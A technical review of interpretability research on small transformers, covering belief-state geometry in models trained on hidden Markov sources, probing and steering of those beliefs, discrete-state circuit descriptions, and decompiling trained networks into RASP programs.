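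*A Toy Model of Universality* reports measurements from one network trained on permutations of five objects. Parity and the standard representation accounted for more than 99.9% of the variation in the input and output weights and about 90% of the variation in the hidden layer, but the part corresponding to the product ρ(*ab*) made up only 12% of the hidden layer's variation. Removing the product terms raised the loss from almost zero to about 21, while keeping only those terms left it near zero. The product terms are clearly important, but a network that combines cosets also needs information about the product, so these results don't show which account is correct.

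A difference in architecture can't explain the disagreement either, because both teams studied the same kind of network on the same group. Chughtai and colleagues studied both transformers and simple networks with one hidden layer. Stander and colleagues trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer on permutations of five and six objects.

In 2024, Wu and colleagues returned to networks with one hidden layer and combined the two ideas. In their account, the neurons use a representation, but only through a finite set of directions that its matrices permute. Such sets correspond to cosets, which explains why both earlier teams found supporting evidence. To compare the explanations, they tried to turn each one into a proof that a given network reaches a certain accuracy. They obtained strong guarantees for many of the networks from their own account, but no useful ones from the earlier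 explanations alone. The remaining networks may multiply in another way, or follow the same method too loosely for the proof to work.

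## Belief states in models trained on random finite-state sources

In a deterministic automaton, the symbols read so far determine the state. A hidden Markov source is a random automaton that produces symbols instead of reading them. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer who sees only the symbols can at best assign a probability to each state, and these probabilities are the observer's belief. A transformer that predicts such a source as well as possible needs the information in this belief, so researchers know what to look for in its activations.

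### How a belief changes with each symbol

A simple source emits a 0, then a 1, then the result of a coin flip, and starts again. Its three states differ in what comes next. If an observer gives each state a probability of 1/3, the probability of seeing the fixed 1 next is 1/3, and the probability of seeing a coin flip that gives 1 is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, so the total probability of seeing a 1 is 1/2. After the observer sees a 1, the probability is 2/3 that it was the fixed 1 and the coin flip comes next, and 1/3 that it was the coin flip and the 0 comes next.

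In general, let the row vector η hold the belief, and let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that a source in state *i* emits *x* and moves to state *j*. After the observer sees *x*, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator is the total probability of *x*. In the example, the numerator is (1/6, 0, 1/3) and the denominator is 1/2. The table continues with two more symbols.

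| Seen so far | Fixed 0 next | Fixed 1 next | Coin flip next | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| `1` | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| `10` | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| `101` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The beliefs after `10` and `101` give the same prediction for the next symbol but not for the one after it. If the next symbol is 0, the one after it must be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A recurrent network has to represent these beliefs differently even if it only predicts one symbol ahead, because it can't go back to the earlier symbols. A transformer can go back to them, so it is less obvious that it needs to represent the beliefs differently.

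### A fractal in the residual stream

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example above to explain the theory and reports experiments on two other sources. The first, Mess3, has three states and the symbols A, B and C. At each step, it stays in its current state 90% of the time and moves to each of the others 5% of the time. Each state has its own letter. After moving or staying, the source has an 85% chance of emitting the letter of the state it is in. If all three states start out equally likely, an A raises the probability of the first state to 85%. If a B follows, the three probabilities become 36%, 59% and 5%.

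Three probabilities that add up to one correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty in one of the three possibilities. Each letter moves every point of the triangle by a fixed rule. Applying the three rules repeatedly, in every possible order, produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers, one head per layer and a width of 64 on strings of ten symbols. They then ran it on every possible input and fitted a linear regression

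$$b \approx W a + c$$

from the last residual-stream vector *a* to the correct belief *b*. The fitted points reproduced the fractal in detail.

A regression with 64 input variables might be flexible enough to produce a fractal that isn't in the model's activations, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression placed all the points at the centre of the triangle.

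These controls show that the activations contain the belief, but in Mess3 the belief is hard to distinguish from the next-symbol probabilities the network is trained to output. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that for this source each is a linear function of the other, so linear probes cannot be used to determine which of the two a network represents. A network that predicts Mess3 well has to compute those probabilities, so finding the fractal in its activations is less surprising than it seems.

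The second source avoids this problem. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. There are 36 possible beliefs, and many of them give the same prediction for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between pairs of beliefs with the distances between the corresponding points in the network. The distances between beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's distances, while the distances between next-symbol probabilities accounted for only 31%. The network therefore keeps some distinctions that its next prediction doesn't require.

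However, the regression could not recover the full set of beliefs from any single layer, only from the vectors of all layers joined together. Shai and colleagues expected the last layer to drop distinctions that don't affect the next symbol, but they made no prediction about how the remaining distinctions would be spread across layers. The joined vector is also several times longer than a single layer's vector, which gives the regression more input features.

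Computational mechanics, the theory behind these experiments, starts from the source and derives which pasts an optimal predictor must distinguish. It can therefore predict an intricate shape before anyone looks inside the network, which few interpretability hypotheses can do. Because it starts from the source, the theory applies to any predictor that is good enough, whatever its algorithm, and doesn't explain how a transformer computes the belief. It also doesn't require the belief to be linearly readable. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-written weights that predicts the three-bit source perfectly but does not represent the beliefs linearly. They say they have not tested whether their trained networks contain a circuit for updating beliefs.

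Later work extended the same kind of explanation to more complex sources. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent sources so that each symbol encoded one output from every source. A belief over all 243 combinations of states varies in 242 dimensions, whereas five separate beliefs, one per source, need only ten. During training, the activations shrank to about ten dimensions.

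### How attention approximates the update

The exact belief update is recursive, since each belief depends on the previous one. A single attention layer can't work this way because it processes all positions at once and adds up information from them. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer transformers on versions of Mess3 to find out what they do instead.

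In these networks, attention depended almost entirely on distance and hardly at all on which letters the string contained. The value vectors formed three groups, one per letter, pointing towards the corners of a triangle. This suggests a sum in which every letter contributes separately. Let *m* be the probability of moving to each of the other two states, π the belief before any symbol, and $b_z$ the belief after seeing only the letter *z*. For Mess3, the sum at position *d* is

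$$\bar r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} (1-3m)^{d-s}\,\big(b_{z_s} - \pi\big).$$

The factor 1 − 3*m* measures how quickly a letter becomes uninformative about the current state. When *m* is at most 1/3, each move amounts to drawing a new state at random with probability 3*m* and otherwise staying in the same state. An old letter is informative only if the source has not drawn a new state since.

The sum differs from the exact belief because it treats each letter as if it were the only one seen. Suppose *m* is 15% and, 60% of the time, the source emits the letter of the state it enters.

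| String | Belief | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `AB` | exact | 32% | 51% | 17% |
| `AB` | sum | 35% | 53% | 13% |
| `AAAA` | exact | 81% | 10% | 10% |
| `AAAA` | sum | 87% | 6% | 6% |

An observer who is already fairly sure of the first state learns little from another A. The sum weights each A only by its age, so repeated As push its estimated probability of that state too high.

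After attention, the trained networks' activations formed a fractal that matched the sum, and after the feed-forward layer they formed one that matched the exact beliefs. The feed-forward layer evidently corrects the sum, but Piotrowski and colleagues describe this step only as a smooth warping and do not work out its mathematics. The layer works on one position at a time, so it can correct the sum only where pasts with similar sums also have similar exact beliefs.

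The first position received more attention than the formula alone would suggest, but its value vector was shorter by the amount needed to offset the excess. This also fits the account, because only the product of attention weight and value vector matters, as in the bracket models of Wen and colleagues.

The most demanding test used sources that rarely stay in the same state. When *m* is above 1/3, the factor 1 − 3*m* is negative, so an A is evidence for the first state at the current step, against it one step later, and for it again the step after that. Attention weights can't be negative, so the formula implies that one head is not enough. Networks with one head recovered only part of the geometry and predicted worse. Networks with two heads learned value vectors pointing in opposite directions, with one head attending to tokens at even distances and the other to tokens at odd distances.

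The embeddings of the first two positions pointed in the opposite direction to the prediction, and the team doesn't know why. The fit was close when the source emitted the matching letter between 20% and 60% of the time and gradually worsened outside that range. The formula can also give negative probabilities when letters are very informative. With the settings that Shai and colleagues used, it gives the third state a probability of −14% after `AB`.

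Of the belief-state studies discussed here, only the one by Piotrowski and colleagues explains how trained weights compute something close to the belief, but it covers the attention layer much better than the feed-forward layer. They based their explanation on attention patterns, value vectors and the comparison of architectures, and did not alter activations to check that the network relies on the sum.

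### Steering a network's belief

As with depth in bracket models, a belief that a probe can read may have no effect on the output. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this on Shai and colleagues' Mess3 network in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They used a fitted probe to calculate how the activation should change for a given change in belief, made that change, and compared the network's output with the correct probabilities for the new belief.

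| How the researchers found the directions | Squared error in reading the belief | Squared error after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Training on the results of interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression, the method that had revealed the fractal, read the belief best, but steering along its directions had virtually no effect. The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. If the activations are split into uncorrelated directions, the weight on each one is

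$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the belief}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n},$$

where λ is the strength of the penalty and *n* the number of examples. Without a penalty, a direction along which the activations barely vary can receive a huge weight. A covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001 give a weight of 10, while a covariance of 0.8 and a variance of 5 give only 0.16. If λ/*n* is 0.01, the first weight falls to about 0.1 and the second hardly changes. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with almost no variance held 91.5% of the ordinary probe's squared weight, so most of the steering went into a direction that has next to no influence on the output.

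Emneby and colleagues found that even on held-out strings, the ordinary probe read beliefs about ten times more accurately than the penalised one, so testing on them would not have exposed this. Shai and colleagues' regression is therefore good evidence that the information is present, but poor evidence about which directions the network uses.

The successful steering was done at the final layer normalisation, after which only the output layer remains. Because beliefs and next-symbol probabilities are equivalent in Mess3, the result shows that the output layer computes its probabilities from these directions, but not that earlier layers use one belief to compute the next.

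In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on pairs of sources that influence each other, and could steer the network's beliefs about the two sources separately. When they replaced the belief about one source with the belief from a different string, the predictions moved about 98% of the way from their original values to those expected under the new belief. Mixing the old and new beliefs gave intermediate predictions. The steering did not work for some other sources.

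Balcells and colleagues looked for belief states in six pretrained language models, which had to infer the source from a prompt of 20,000 symbols. Across 40 sources, linear probes at the best layer explained 83% to 99% of the variance in the belief states. Inserting a different belief state at the last ten positions shifted the models' predictions towards the ones that state implies, most reliably in the final third of the layers. Inserting a random belief state did not bring the predictions closer to those same ones. When the insertion was made in early layers, later layers often restored the original prediction.

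Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that the next-symbol probabilities contained in a belief could be causing these effects. They also changed beliefs without changing those probabilities, and the change remained readable in later layers, but it is unresolved whether it affects predictions further ahead. A researcher could test this on the source with the coin flip by replacing the belief after `10` with the belief after `101`, which leaves the next prediction at one half, then appending a 0 and checking whether the network predicts another 0 instead of a 1.

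### When a few discrete states describe the network

A belief can take infinitely many values even though the source has only a few states, so it would be simpler to describe a network as switching between a few states of its own. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) presents a benchmark for such descriptions. The revised version, discussed here, replaced the design and main results of an exploratory version from May 2026.

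All the sources in the main experiment have four hidden states, six symbols and the same probabilities of moving between states. They differ in how clearly the symbols reveal the state. The first state emits its most common symbol 78% of the time in the easy version, 45% in the medium one and 24% in the hard one. X trained five two-layer transformers on each version until their loss was within 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible.

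To extract a description, X grouped the activations after the second layer into four clusters and matched each cluster to a hidden state. It then counted how often the network moved from one cluster to another on new strings and compared the resulting table with the true one. The task is made somewhat easier by giving the method the number of states and using their true labels for the matching. The next table gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities, where lower is better.

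| Source of the states | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Clusters of the last four symbols | 1.032 | 0.964 | 0.779 |
| Random states | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

The four-state description passes on the easy source, but an untrained network does almost as well, so this result isn't evidence of learning. On the medium source, training makes a clear difference. On the hard source, the description is no better than random states, even though these networks also predict almost optimally.

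X also checked whether the recovered states behave like a Markov chain, in which the current state helps predict the next one and earlier states add little. Knowing the current state reduced the error in predicting the next one by 0.104 nats on the easy source, 0.032 on the medium one and almost nothing on the hard one. Knowing the previous state helped much less. A sparse autoencoder did not improve the recovered transitions on any of the three sources.

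The failure on the hard source counts against the four-state description, but not against the claim that the model represents beliefs. An observer with exact beliefs would guess the hidden state correctly 56% of the time on the easy source and only 38% on the hard one. When evidence about the hidden state is this weak, a good predictor's beliefs mostly lie between the corners of the belief simplex and need not form four separate groups.

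A linear probe accounted for 93%, 85% and 78% of the variation in belief states in the trained networks, but it did about as well on untrained ones, and a probe given only the last four symbols did as well or better. In Shai and colleagues' network, by contrast, the fractal appeared only with training. The difference may be because a symbol's influence on the hidden state fades faster in X's sources, by at least 35% per step, compared with 15% in Shai and colleagues' Mess3. The last few symbols therefore largely determine the belief, and an untrained network can preserve those symbols in scrambled form.

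Two interventions gave the same ranking as the transition tables. In the first, X replaced an activation with one from another string. On the easy source, this changed the output by an average of 0.009 when both activations were in the same cluster and 0.236 when they were in different clusters. On the hard source, the figures were 0.001 and 0.003. In the second, X replaced an activation with the centre of a cluster and compared the output with the symbol probabilities of the matching hidden state. Using the right cluster instead of a wrong one made a large difference on the easy and medium sources and almost none on the hard one.

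These interventions are weaker evidence of a causal role than they seem, because they take place after the last layer, where a swap makes the network output the other string's prediction. The first test therefore measures whether strings in the same cluster lead to similar predictions, which a researcher could check without changing any activations. A swap after the first layer would be a stricter test, because the second layer would still have to use the state.

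## Turning trained transformers into readable programs

Most explanations in the earlier cases are verbal. For example, one head counts brackets, another looks up the top of the stack, and a feed-forward layer turns the result into a prediction. A program is a stricter explanation because a researcher can run it on any string and compare its output with the network's. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from ordinary trained transformers. Their method rewrites the entire network as a program and then removes the unnecessary parts.

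### Writing programs with attention

Weiss and colleagues designed RASP in 2021 so that each of its operations corresponds to something a transformer can do. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), a RASP program starts with the symbols of a string, their positions counted from 0, and the string's length. It builds new sequences from these with three kinds of operation. Position-wise operations calculate a new value at each position from the values already there, like a feed-forward layer. The `select` operation records which pairs of positions meet a condition, giving a yes-or-no attention pattern. The `aggregate` operation averages the values at the selected positions, as an attention head does.

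This program reverses a string:

```
mirror = length - indices - 1
pick = select(indices, mirror, ==)
reversed = aggregate(pick, tokens)
```

For `abc`, the values of `mirror` are 2, 1 and 0. Each position selects the position whose number equals its `mirror` value, so position 0 reads from position 2, position 1 from itself and position 2 from position 0. The result is `cba`.

*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) reports that Weiss and colleagues also wrote a RASP program for Dyck-k. Like Yao and colleagues' hand-built network, this program shows only what a transformer could do. Weiss and colleagues also compared their programs with transformers trained on the same tasks. The attention patterns were similar to varying degrees, and for reversing a string they matched only partly.

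Short programs may still help to predict how trained networks behave. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) argues that transformers trained on short strings can learn to handle longer ones if a simple program solves the task at every length. Some programs in full RASP are hard to learn, and its way of handling positions can require different weights for each string length, so the paper defines a restricted version, RASP-L, which limits calculations with positions. But even if RASP-L and the counting language C-RASP perfectly predicted which tasks transformers generalise on, that would not show that the networks carry out such programs.

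### Networks that are readable by design

In 2023, Lindner and colleagues introduced Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It encodes selections in attention matrices and implements position-wise operations as lookup tables or approximations. Compiled networks are useful for testing interpretability methods because the correct explanation is known in advance. Several researchers have trained systems to recover the programs from compiled weights, but their success may not carry over to trained weights, which are less neatly arranged.

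In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) instead constrained the training. In their networks, each attention head reads a fixed set of named variables, attends to exactly one position and writes its result to its own part of the residual stream. After training, the researchers made all the weights discrete and converted the network into Python code.

The code can be very long. The best program for Dyck-1 had 9,975 lines, which automatic pruning reduced to 892, and the best one for Dyck-2 had 5,406, reduced to 733. One strategy in programs for bracket languages is to copy the previous symbol to each position, look for neighbouring symbols that can't occur together, and pass any failure on to later positions. This would catch `(]` but not `([]]`, in which every neighbouring pair is possible.

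The constraints also make training harder. Reversing a string takes a two-layer program with one head per layer, but networks trained from random weights got only about 24% of the symbols right on strings of up to 16 symbols. When Friedman and colleagues set the variables and attention conditions by hand and trained only the rest, two of three runs reached 99.9% and the third 81%. When they trained only the second layer's attention condition, accuracy fell to between 19% and 40%, so the attention patterns were evidently hard to learn.

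A more specialised design can avoid this problem. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer with 280 learnable parameters that evaluates bracketed logical formulas. It keeps running totals of opening and closing brackets, evaluates the most deeply nested parts, and repeats this until a single value remains. After training on formulas of depth one and two, it had readable weights and evaluated longer formulas perfectly. However, the architecture supplies the running totals and the repetition, so this result provides little evidence about what an ordinary transformer would learn.

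### Rewriting a trained network exactly

Huang and colleagues did not change the architecture or the training. Their version of RASP, D-RASP, uses softmax attention instead of yes-or-no selections, so it can express a trained head without approximating it. Its starting variables, `token` and `pos`, are lists of zeros with a single 1 that marks the current symbol or position.

Let $t_i$ and $p_i$ be these lists at position $i$. The residual stream begins as $E t_i + P p_i$, where the matrices $E$ and $P$ contain the learned vectors for symbols and positions. An attention score multiplies one such sum by another, which gives four terms:

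$$s_{ij} = t_i^\top A_{tt}\, t_j + t_i^\top A_{tp}\, p_j + p_i^\top A_{pt}\, t_j + p_i^\top A_{pp}\, p_j, \qquad A_{tt} = E^\top Q^\top K E,$$

where $Q$ and $K$ are the head's query and key matrices and the other three tables have the same form. $A_{tt}$ has one row for each symbol that may be reading and one column for each symbol it may read from. The first term picks out a single entry, for example the score that a closing bracket gives to an opening one. The table has the same size whether the residual stream has 16 numbers or 256, and its rows and columns have obvious meanings, unlike those of $Q$ and $K$.

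The head's output splits in the same way, into a weighted average of the symbols and a weighted average of the positions. Each becomes a new variable, and the next layer's scores have terms for every pair of variables. Feed-forward layers become position-wise operations. Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting program gives exactly the same outputs as the network if layer normalisation is linear.

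Ordinary layer normalisation isn't linear, because it divides a vector by its own standard deviation. The divisor depends on all the terms in the sum, so the contributions of the separate terms can't be traced independently. The method replaces it as follows:

$$\frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \quad\longrightarrow\quad (x - \bar{x})\,\gamma' + \beta,$$

where $\gamma'$ is the same for every string and position. This works if the standard deviation hardly varies, or if its variation has no effect on the answer.

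Earlier work found that language models can be fine-tuned to use linear normalisation with little loss in performance. Huang and colleagues don't fine-tune the network's weights, so they rely on training to have produced a network that already works with it. Linear normalisation scales by a constant factor, so it can't restore signals that shrink as the string grows. This technique matters in the theory of bracket models, where both Yao and colleagues' hand-built network and Wen and colleagues' solution with uniform attention use it.

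### From 16 million lines to three

The exact program is usually far too long to read. One network in the study has four layers with four heads each, and outputs the most frequent letter of a string. Its program starts with two variables. In every layer, each of the four heads produces a new version of each existing variable, which multiplies the number of variables by five. Treating the feed-forward layer as a separate function of each variable then doubles that number.

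| Layer | Variables entering | Variables leaving | Lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 34 |
| 2 | 20 | 200 | 1,780 |
| 3 | 200 | 2,000 | 161,800 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 16,018,000 |
| Output | 20,000 | – | 20,002 |

The total is 16,201,616 lines. Nearly all of them are in the last layer, where each head has to compare every pair of 2,000 variables.

To find out which lines matter, Huang and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each connection. They train the gates to keep the output close to the original network's while leaving as few connections open as possible. A closed connection passes on the same vector for every string and position. They train this vector too, to keep the pruned network as close as possible to the original, which avoids some of the damage that an unfamiliar vector of zeros could do.

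The researchers prune the program in stages without ever writing it out in full. They first prune connections between whole components, then separate the surviving connections into paths and prune those, and finally prune the individual terms of the attention scores. For the most-frequent-letter network, this leaves three lines, which average all symbols so far with equal weight, use each letter's share as its score, and apply a softmax.

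A one-layer network for the same task has an exact program of 56 lines, which shrinks to the same three lines. The reduction from 16 million lines therefore reflects the number of paths in a deep transformer more than the difficulty of understanding this one.

The last step is to replace the remaining learned parts with simple ones from a library. An attention table may become "attend to the same symbol", "attend to the previous position" or "attend to the start marker". A feed-forward function may become one that passes its input on unchanged or one that keeps only the largest entry. If nothing in the library works for a table, the researchers push its entries towards zero and whole numbers, and a reader has to interpret what is left. This is the more common case, as simple parts replaced only 34% of the attention tables, 30% of the output tables and 19% of the feed-forward functions in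 the published programs.

### What a 90% match means

The translation may be exact, but the pruned program only approximates the network, and its constants, normalisation factors and sometimes new feed-forward functions are fitted by further training. Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program's output matches the network's on at least 90% of random strings of up to 150 symbols. For formal languages, the outputs match on a string if the program and network classify the same symbols as legal at every position. If disagreements were independent across positions, a 90% match on strings with 150 scored positions would allow a disagreement at only about one position in 1,400.

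Errors may concentrate in one kind of string, as they did in the simplified attention heads of bracket models. A program could fail on every string of a rare kind and still match at least 90% of the time overall. The researchers say they chose the 90% threshold by common sense. For two algorithmic tasks, the versions with simple parts matched only 80% and 86% of the time, although the pruned versions had matched more than 90% of the time.

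A high match also can't show which correct algorithm a network uses, because if the network makes no mistakes, every correct program for the task matches it perfectly, even one written without looking at the network. The evidence about the mechanism comes from the extraction, which starts with the network's own weights and keeps only what its output seems to need. That evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also changed a variable, such as the share of one letter, in both the network and the program and compared the effects.

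The extracted programs are fairly stable across random seeds. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks with different seeds on each of eight algorithmic tasks. For finding the most frequent letter, all ten could be decompiled, and their seven different pruned circuits gave the same program. A program doesn't record which head performs each operation, so it can reveal a similarity that is hard to see in a circuit diagram. For reversing a string without repeated symbols, nine networks gave four different programs. The study did not repeat this test for formal languages, so it doesn't show how much the bracket programs vary.

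### Brackets nested up to four deep

The simplest bracket program comes from a one-layer network for a single bracket type with a depth limit of four. Huang and colleagues write `a` for an opening bracket and `b` for a closing one. The network has to output the set of legal next symbols at every position, including whether the string may end. In simplified notation, the program is:

```
shares = aggregate(all positions so far, token)
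scores = position_wise(shares)
legal = scores > 0
```

The first line gives every symbol the same weight. After `aab`, the network has read four symbols including the start marker, so the shares are 1/4 for the start marker, 1/2 for `a` and 1/4 for `b`.

The researchers inspected the position-wise function on sample inputs and found three rules. Another `a` is legal if the share of `a` minus the share of `b` is less than four times the share of the start marker. A `b` is legal if the share of `a` is larger than the share of `b`. The string may end if the two shares are equal.

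| Read so far | Start | `a` | `b` | `a` minus `b` | Four times start | Legal next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | `a`, end |
| `aab` | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | `a`, `b` |
| `aabb` | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 | 4/5 | `a`, end |
| `aaaa` | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 4/5 | 4/5 | `b` |

The network needs the start marker to tell whether the depth is four, because the difference between the shares of `a` and `b` is the depth divided by the number of symbols read, including the start marker. The start marker occurs exactly once, so its share is 1 divided by the same number. Dividing the difference by the start marker's share therefore gives the depth, which for `aab` is (1/4) ÷ (1/4) = 1. The network doesn't need to divide, because it can compare the difference with four times the start marker's share instead.

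The first layer of Yao and colleagues' network also computes depth divided by position. Their network uses a second layer to look up the top of the stack, but the network here doesn't need one because it handles only one bracket type.

### Unequal weights at other depths

The networks for depth limits of two and twelve use more complicated versions of the same algorithm. In both, attention gives `a` and `b` different weights, so the averages no longer record how often each symbol occurred.

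A network can compensate for this. Suppose each `b` gets twice the weight of an `a` or the start marker. After the balanced string `ab`, the weighted shares are 1/4 for the start marker, 1/4 for `a` and 1/2 for `b`. The feed-forward function can still recognise a balanced string by checking whether the share of `b` is exactly twice that of `a`.

The program for depth two combines such a function with scores taken directly from the current symbol and the weighted averages. It agreed with the network on all test strings, and both were perfect up to 150 symbols. Huang and colleagues relate the unequal weights to Wen and colleagues' balance condition, under which closed pairs must cancel for a network to work at every length. They suggest that the imbalance may cause errors on much longer strings.

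For depth twelve, the network has four layers with two heads each, but its 14-line program uses heads and feed-forward functions from only the first layer. One head weights all symbols equally, and the other gives extra weight to the start marker. Each head feeds its own position-wise function, and the two functions partly correct each other. After a single `a`, the first function wrongly lowers the score for another `a`, but the second raises it by more. A reader who examined only the first function would therefore expect the network to fail on this very short string.

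### Which formal languages could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained networks on 17 regular languages with strings of up to 50 symbols. They tried all 108 combinations of several architectures and training settings, and for each language kept the network that did best on longer strings. The results therefore describe the best networks they found rather than typical ones. For 14 languages, the chosen network was at least 90% accurate on strings of 101 to 150 symbols. Decompilation succeeded for nine of these 14 and for none of the other three.

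Three of the nine successes are on very easy languages and involve no attention. For `1*`, which contains strings of any number of 1s, the program ignores its input and gives the same answer at every position. The other two programs use only the current symbol. One is for `(10)*`, in which `10` repeats any number of times, and the other is for strings that go through the letters `a` to `e` in order.

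The other six do. Three of them are bracket languages. Another consists of strings in which exactly one `d` separates a part made of `a` and `b` from a part made of `b` and `c`. The program for this language gives extra attention weight to `d` and allows different symbols depending on whether a `d` has appeared. For `0*1*0*1*`, a two-layer program detects whether the string already contains a block of 1s, then a block of 0s, then another block of 1s, after which no further 0 is legal.

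The eight networks that could not be decompiled differ greatly in how well they learned their languages.

| Language | Up to 50 symbols | 51–100 | 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bracket type, depth up to three | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No three 0s in a row | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| `(aaaa)*` | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| `(abab)*` | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The last symbol other than 2 is a 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
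| No odd run of 1s followed by an odd run of 0s | 100% | 97.6% | 88.3% |
| Even length and an even number of 1s | 98.9% | 70.5% | 21.6% |
| Number of 0s minus number of 1s divisible by three | 68.1% | 9.5% | 2.3% |

The first five failed for the same reason. No version with linear layer normalisation agreed with the original network on 90% of strings.

A short counting program may not exist for the language in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0, because that language is equivalent to the flip-flop, which C-RASP can't express. Huang and colleagues point out that the perfect accuracy may be due to easy test strings, since they left out the unusually sparse ones that revealed errors in Liu and colleagues' transformers.

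This explanation can't account for the depth-three bracket language, because changing the 4 to a 3 in the depth-four program gives a short and correct program, and the networks for depths two, four and twelve all used similar ones. The depth-three network may use the same algorithm but depend on normalisation to amplify the small differences between shares on long strings, or it may do something else. The study doesn't examine which.

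A program could treat normalisation as another position-wise function. But that function's output would be a vector in the network's own coordinates, so the tables in later steps would no longer have rows and columns labelled with symbols and positions.

### What a failed extraction shows

Huang and colleagues argue that networks which don't generalise probably rely on rules of thumb for which no short program exists. They therefore see the failure to decompile these networks as a finding about the networks rather than a fault of the method.

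Their main results on algorithmic tasks fit this view. Every listed network with at least 90% accuracy on the longest strings could be decompiled, and no other could. Architecture seemed to matter less, since networks with the same number of layers fell into both groups. After 1,400 training steps, one network learning to copy strings without repeated symbols was 99.9% accurate on the training lengths but only 81% accurate on the longest strings. It could not be decompiled at that point, but it could be once training had finished.

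But the test is harder to pass when the network doesn't generalise. A program can match an accurate network just by being correct, but to match one that fails beyond 50 symbols, it also has to reproduce many of the network's mistakes. Those mistakes may be erratic even if the network follows a simple procedure on short strings.

The researchers tested this possibility on six networks that were nearly perfect on the training lengths and poor on the longest strings. When the programs had to match only on strings of up to 50 symbols, three of the six could be decompiled. Decompilation had originally failed for these three because the programs also had to explain behaviour on long strings, but their computation on shorter strings was readable. Huang and colleagues reply that a program for short strings can't explain why the network fails on long ones. That is true, but a researcher could still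 use it to learn what the network does when it works.

In the other three, making normalisation linear reduced the match almost to zero, even on short strings. This doesn't prove that they lack a short program, because five perfectly accurate formal-language networks failed at the same step. Pruning with ordinary normalisation left in place gives better evidence. Most of the networks that failed still needed many connections, which suggests that normalisation wasn't the only obstacle.

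Generalisation and successful decompilation are strongly associated, but the experiment with different random seeds also shows that neither guarantees the other. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, none of the ten networks generalised, yet two could be decompiled. On copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled.

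The three formal languages on which networks did not generalise add little evidence. One network missed the 90% mark by less than two points. Another had not learned its language even at the training lengths, so there was no successful algorithm to extract. Only the network for the language of even-length strings with an even number of 1s clearly learned the short strings and failed on the long ones.

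It is therefore plausible that some networks follow no short program, but a failed decompilation can't establish this for any particular network. A direct test would use networks known to follow a short program that doesn't generalise. For example, a researcher could set the weights by hand so that a network counts brackets correctly for the first 50 symbols and ignores the rest. If the method recovered this program, its failures on other networks would be better evidence that they follow no short program.

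The successes are more informative. When pruning derives a short program from a network's weights, and the program agrees with the network on strings three times as long as those in training, this is much stronger evidence that the network uses a similar procedure than the mere existence of a suitable RASP program.

### Functions described only by samples

About four-fifths of the feed-forward functions in the published programs have no simple replacement. For these, the reader gets a selection of inputs with the scores they produce and has to guess the rule.

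In the program for depth four, the three threshold rules are such a guess. The 99% match between program and network is for the version with the fitted feed-forward function, not one with the rules. The rules are correct at every length, so they can't explain the network's remaining errors on strings of 101 to 150 symbols, where its accuracy falls to 98.3%. A slightly misplaced threshold could cause these errors, because one extra bracket in a string of 150 symbols changes a share by less than one percentage point. A few samples would not be enough to locate the threshold.

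The function receives only the three shares, and legal prefixes of up to 150 symbols produce fewer than 400 combinations of them. A researcher could therefore close the gap easily in this case by comparing the function with the rules on each combination.

The program for `(aa)*`, the strings of even length, leaves more unexplained. It fetches the position of the start marker and passes that and the current position to a feed-forward function. On a sample string, the function correctly allows the string to end at every second position. But the whole task is to decide whether the distance between two positions is even, and the program leaves this to a single function whose workings nobody has described. Based on the samples, the network could have stored whether each position is odd or even and compared the two, or it could have memorised many separate pairs.

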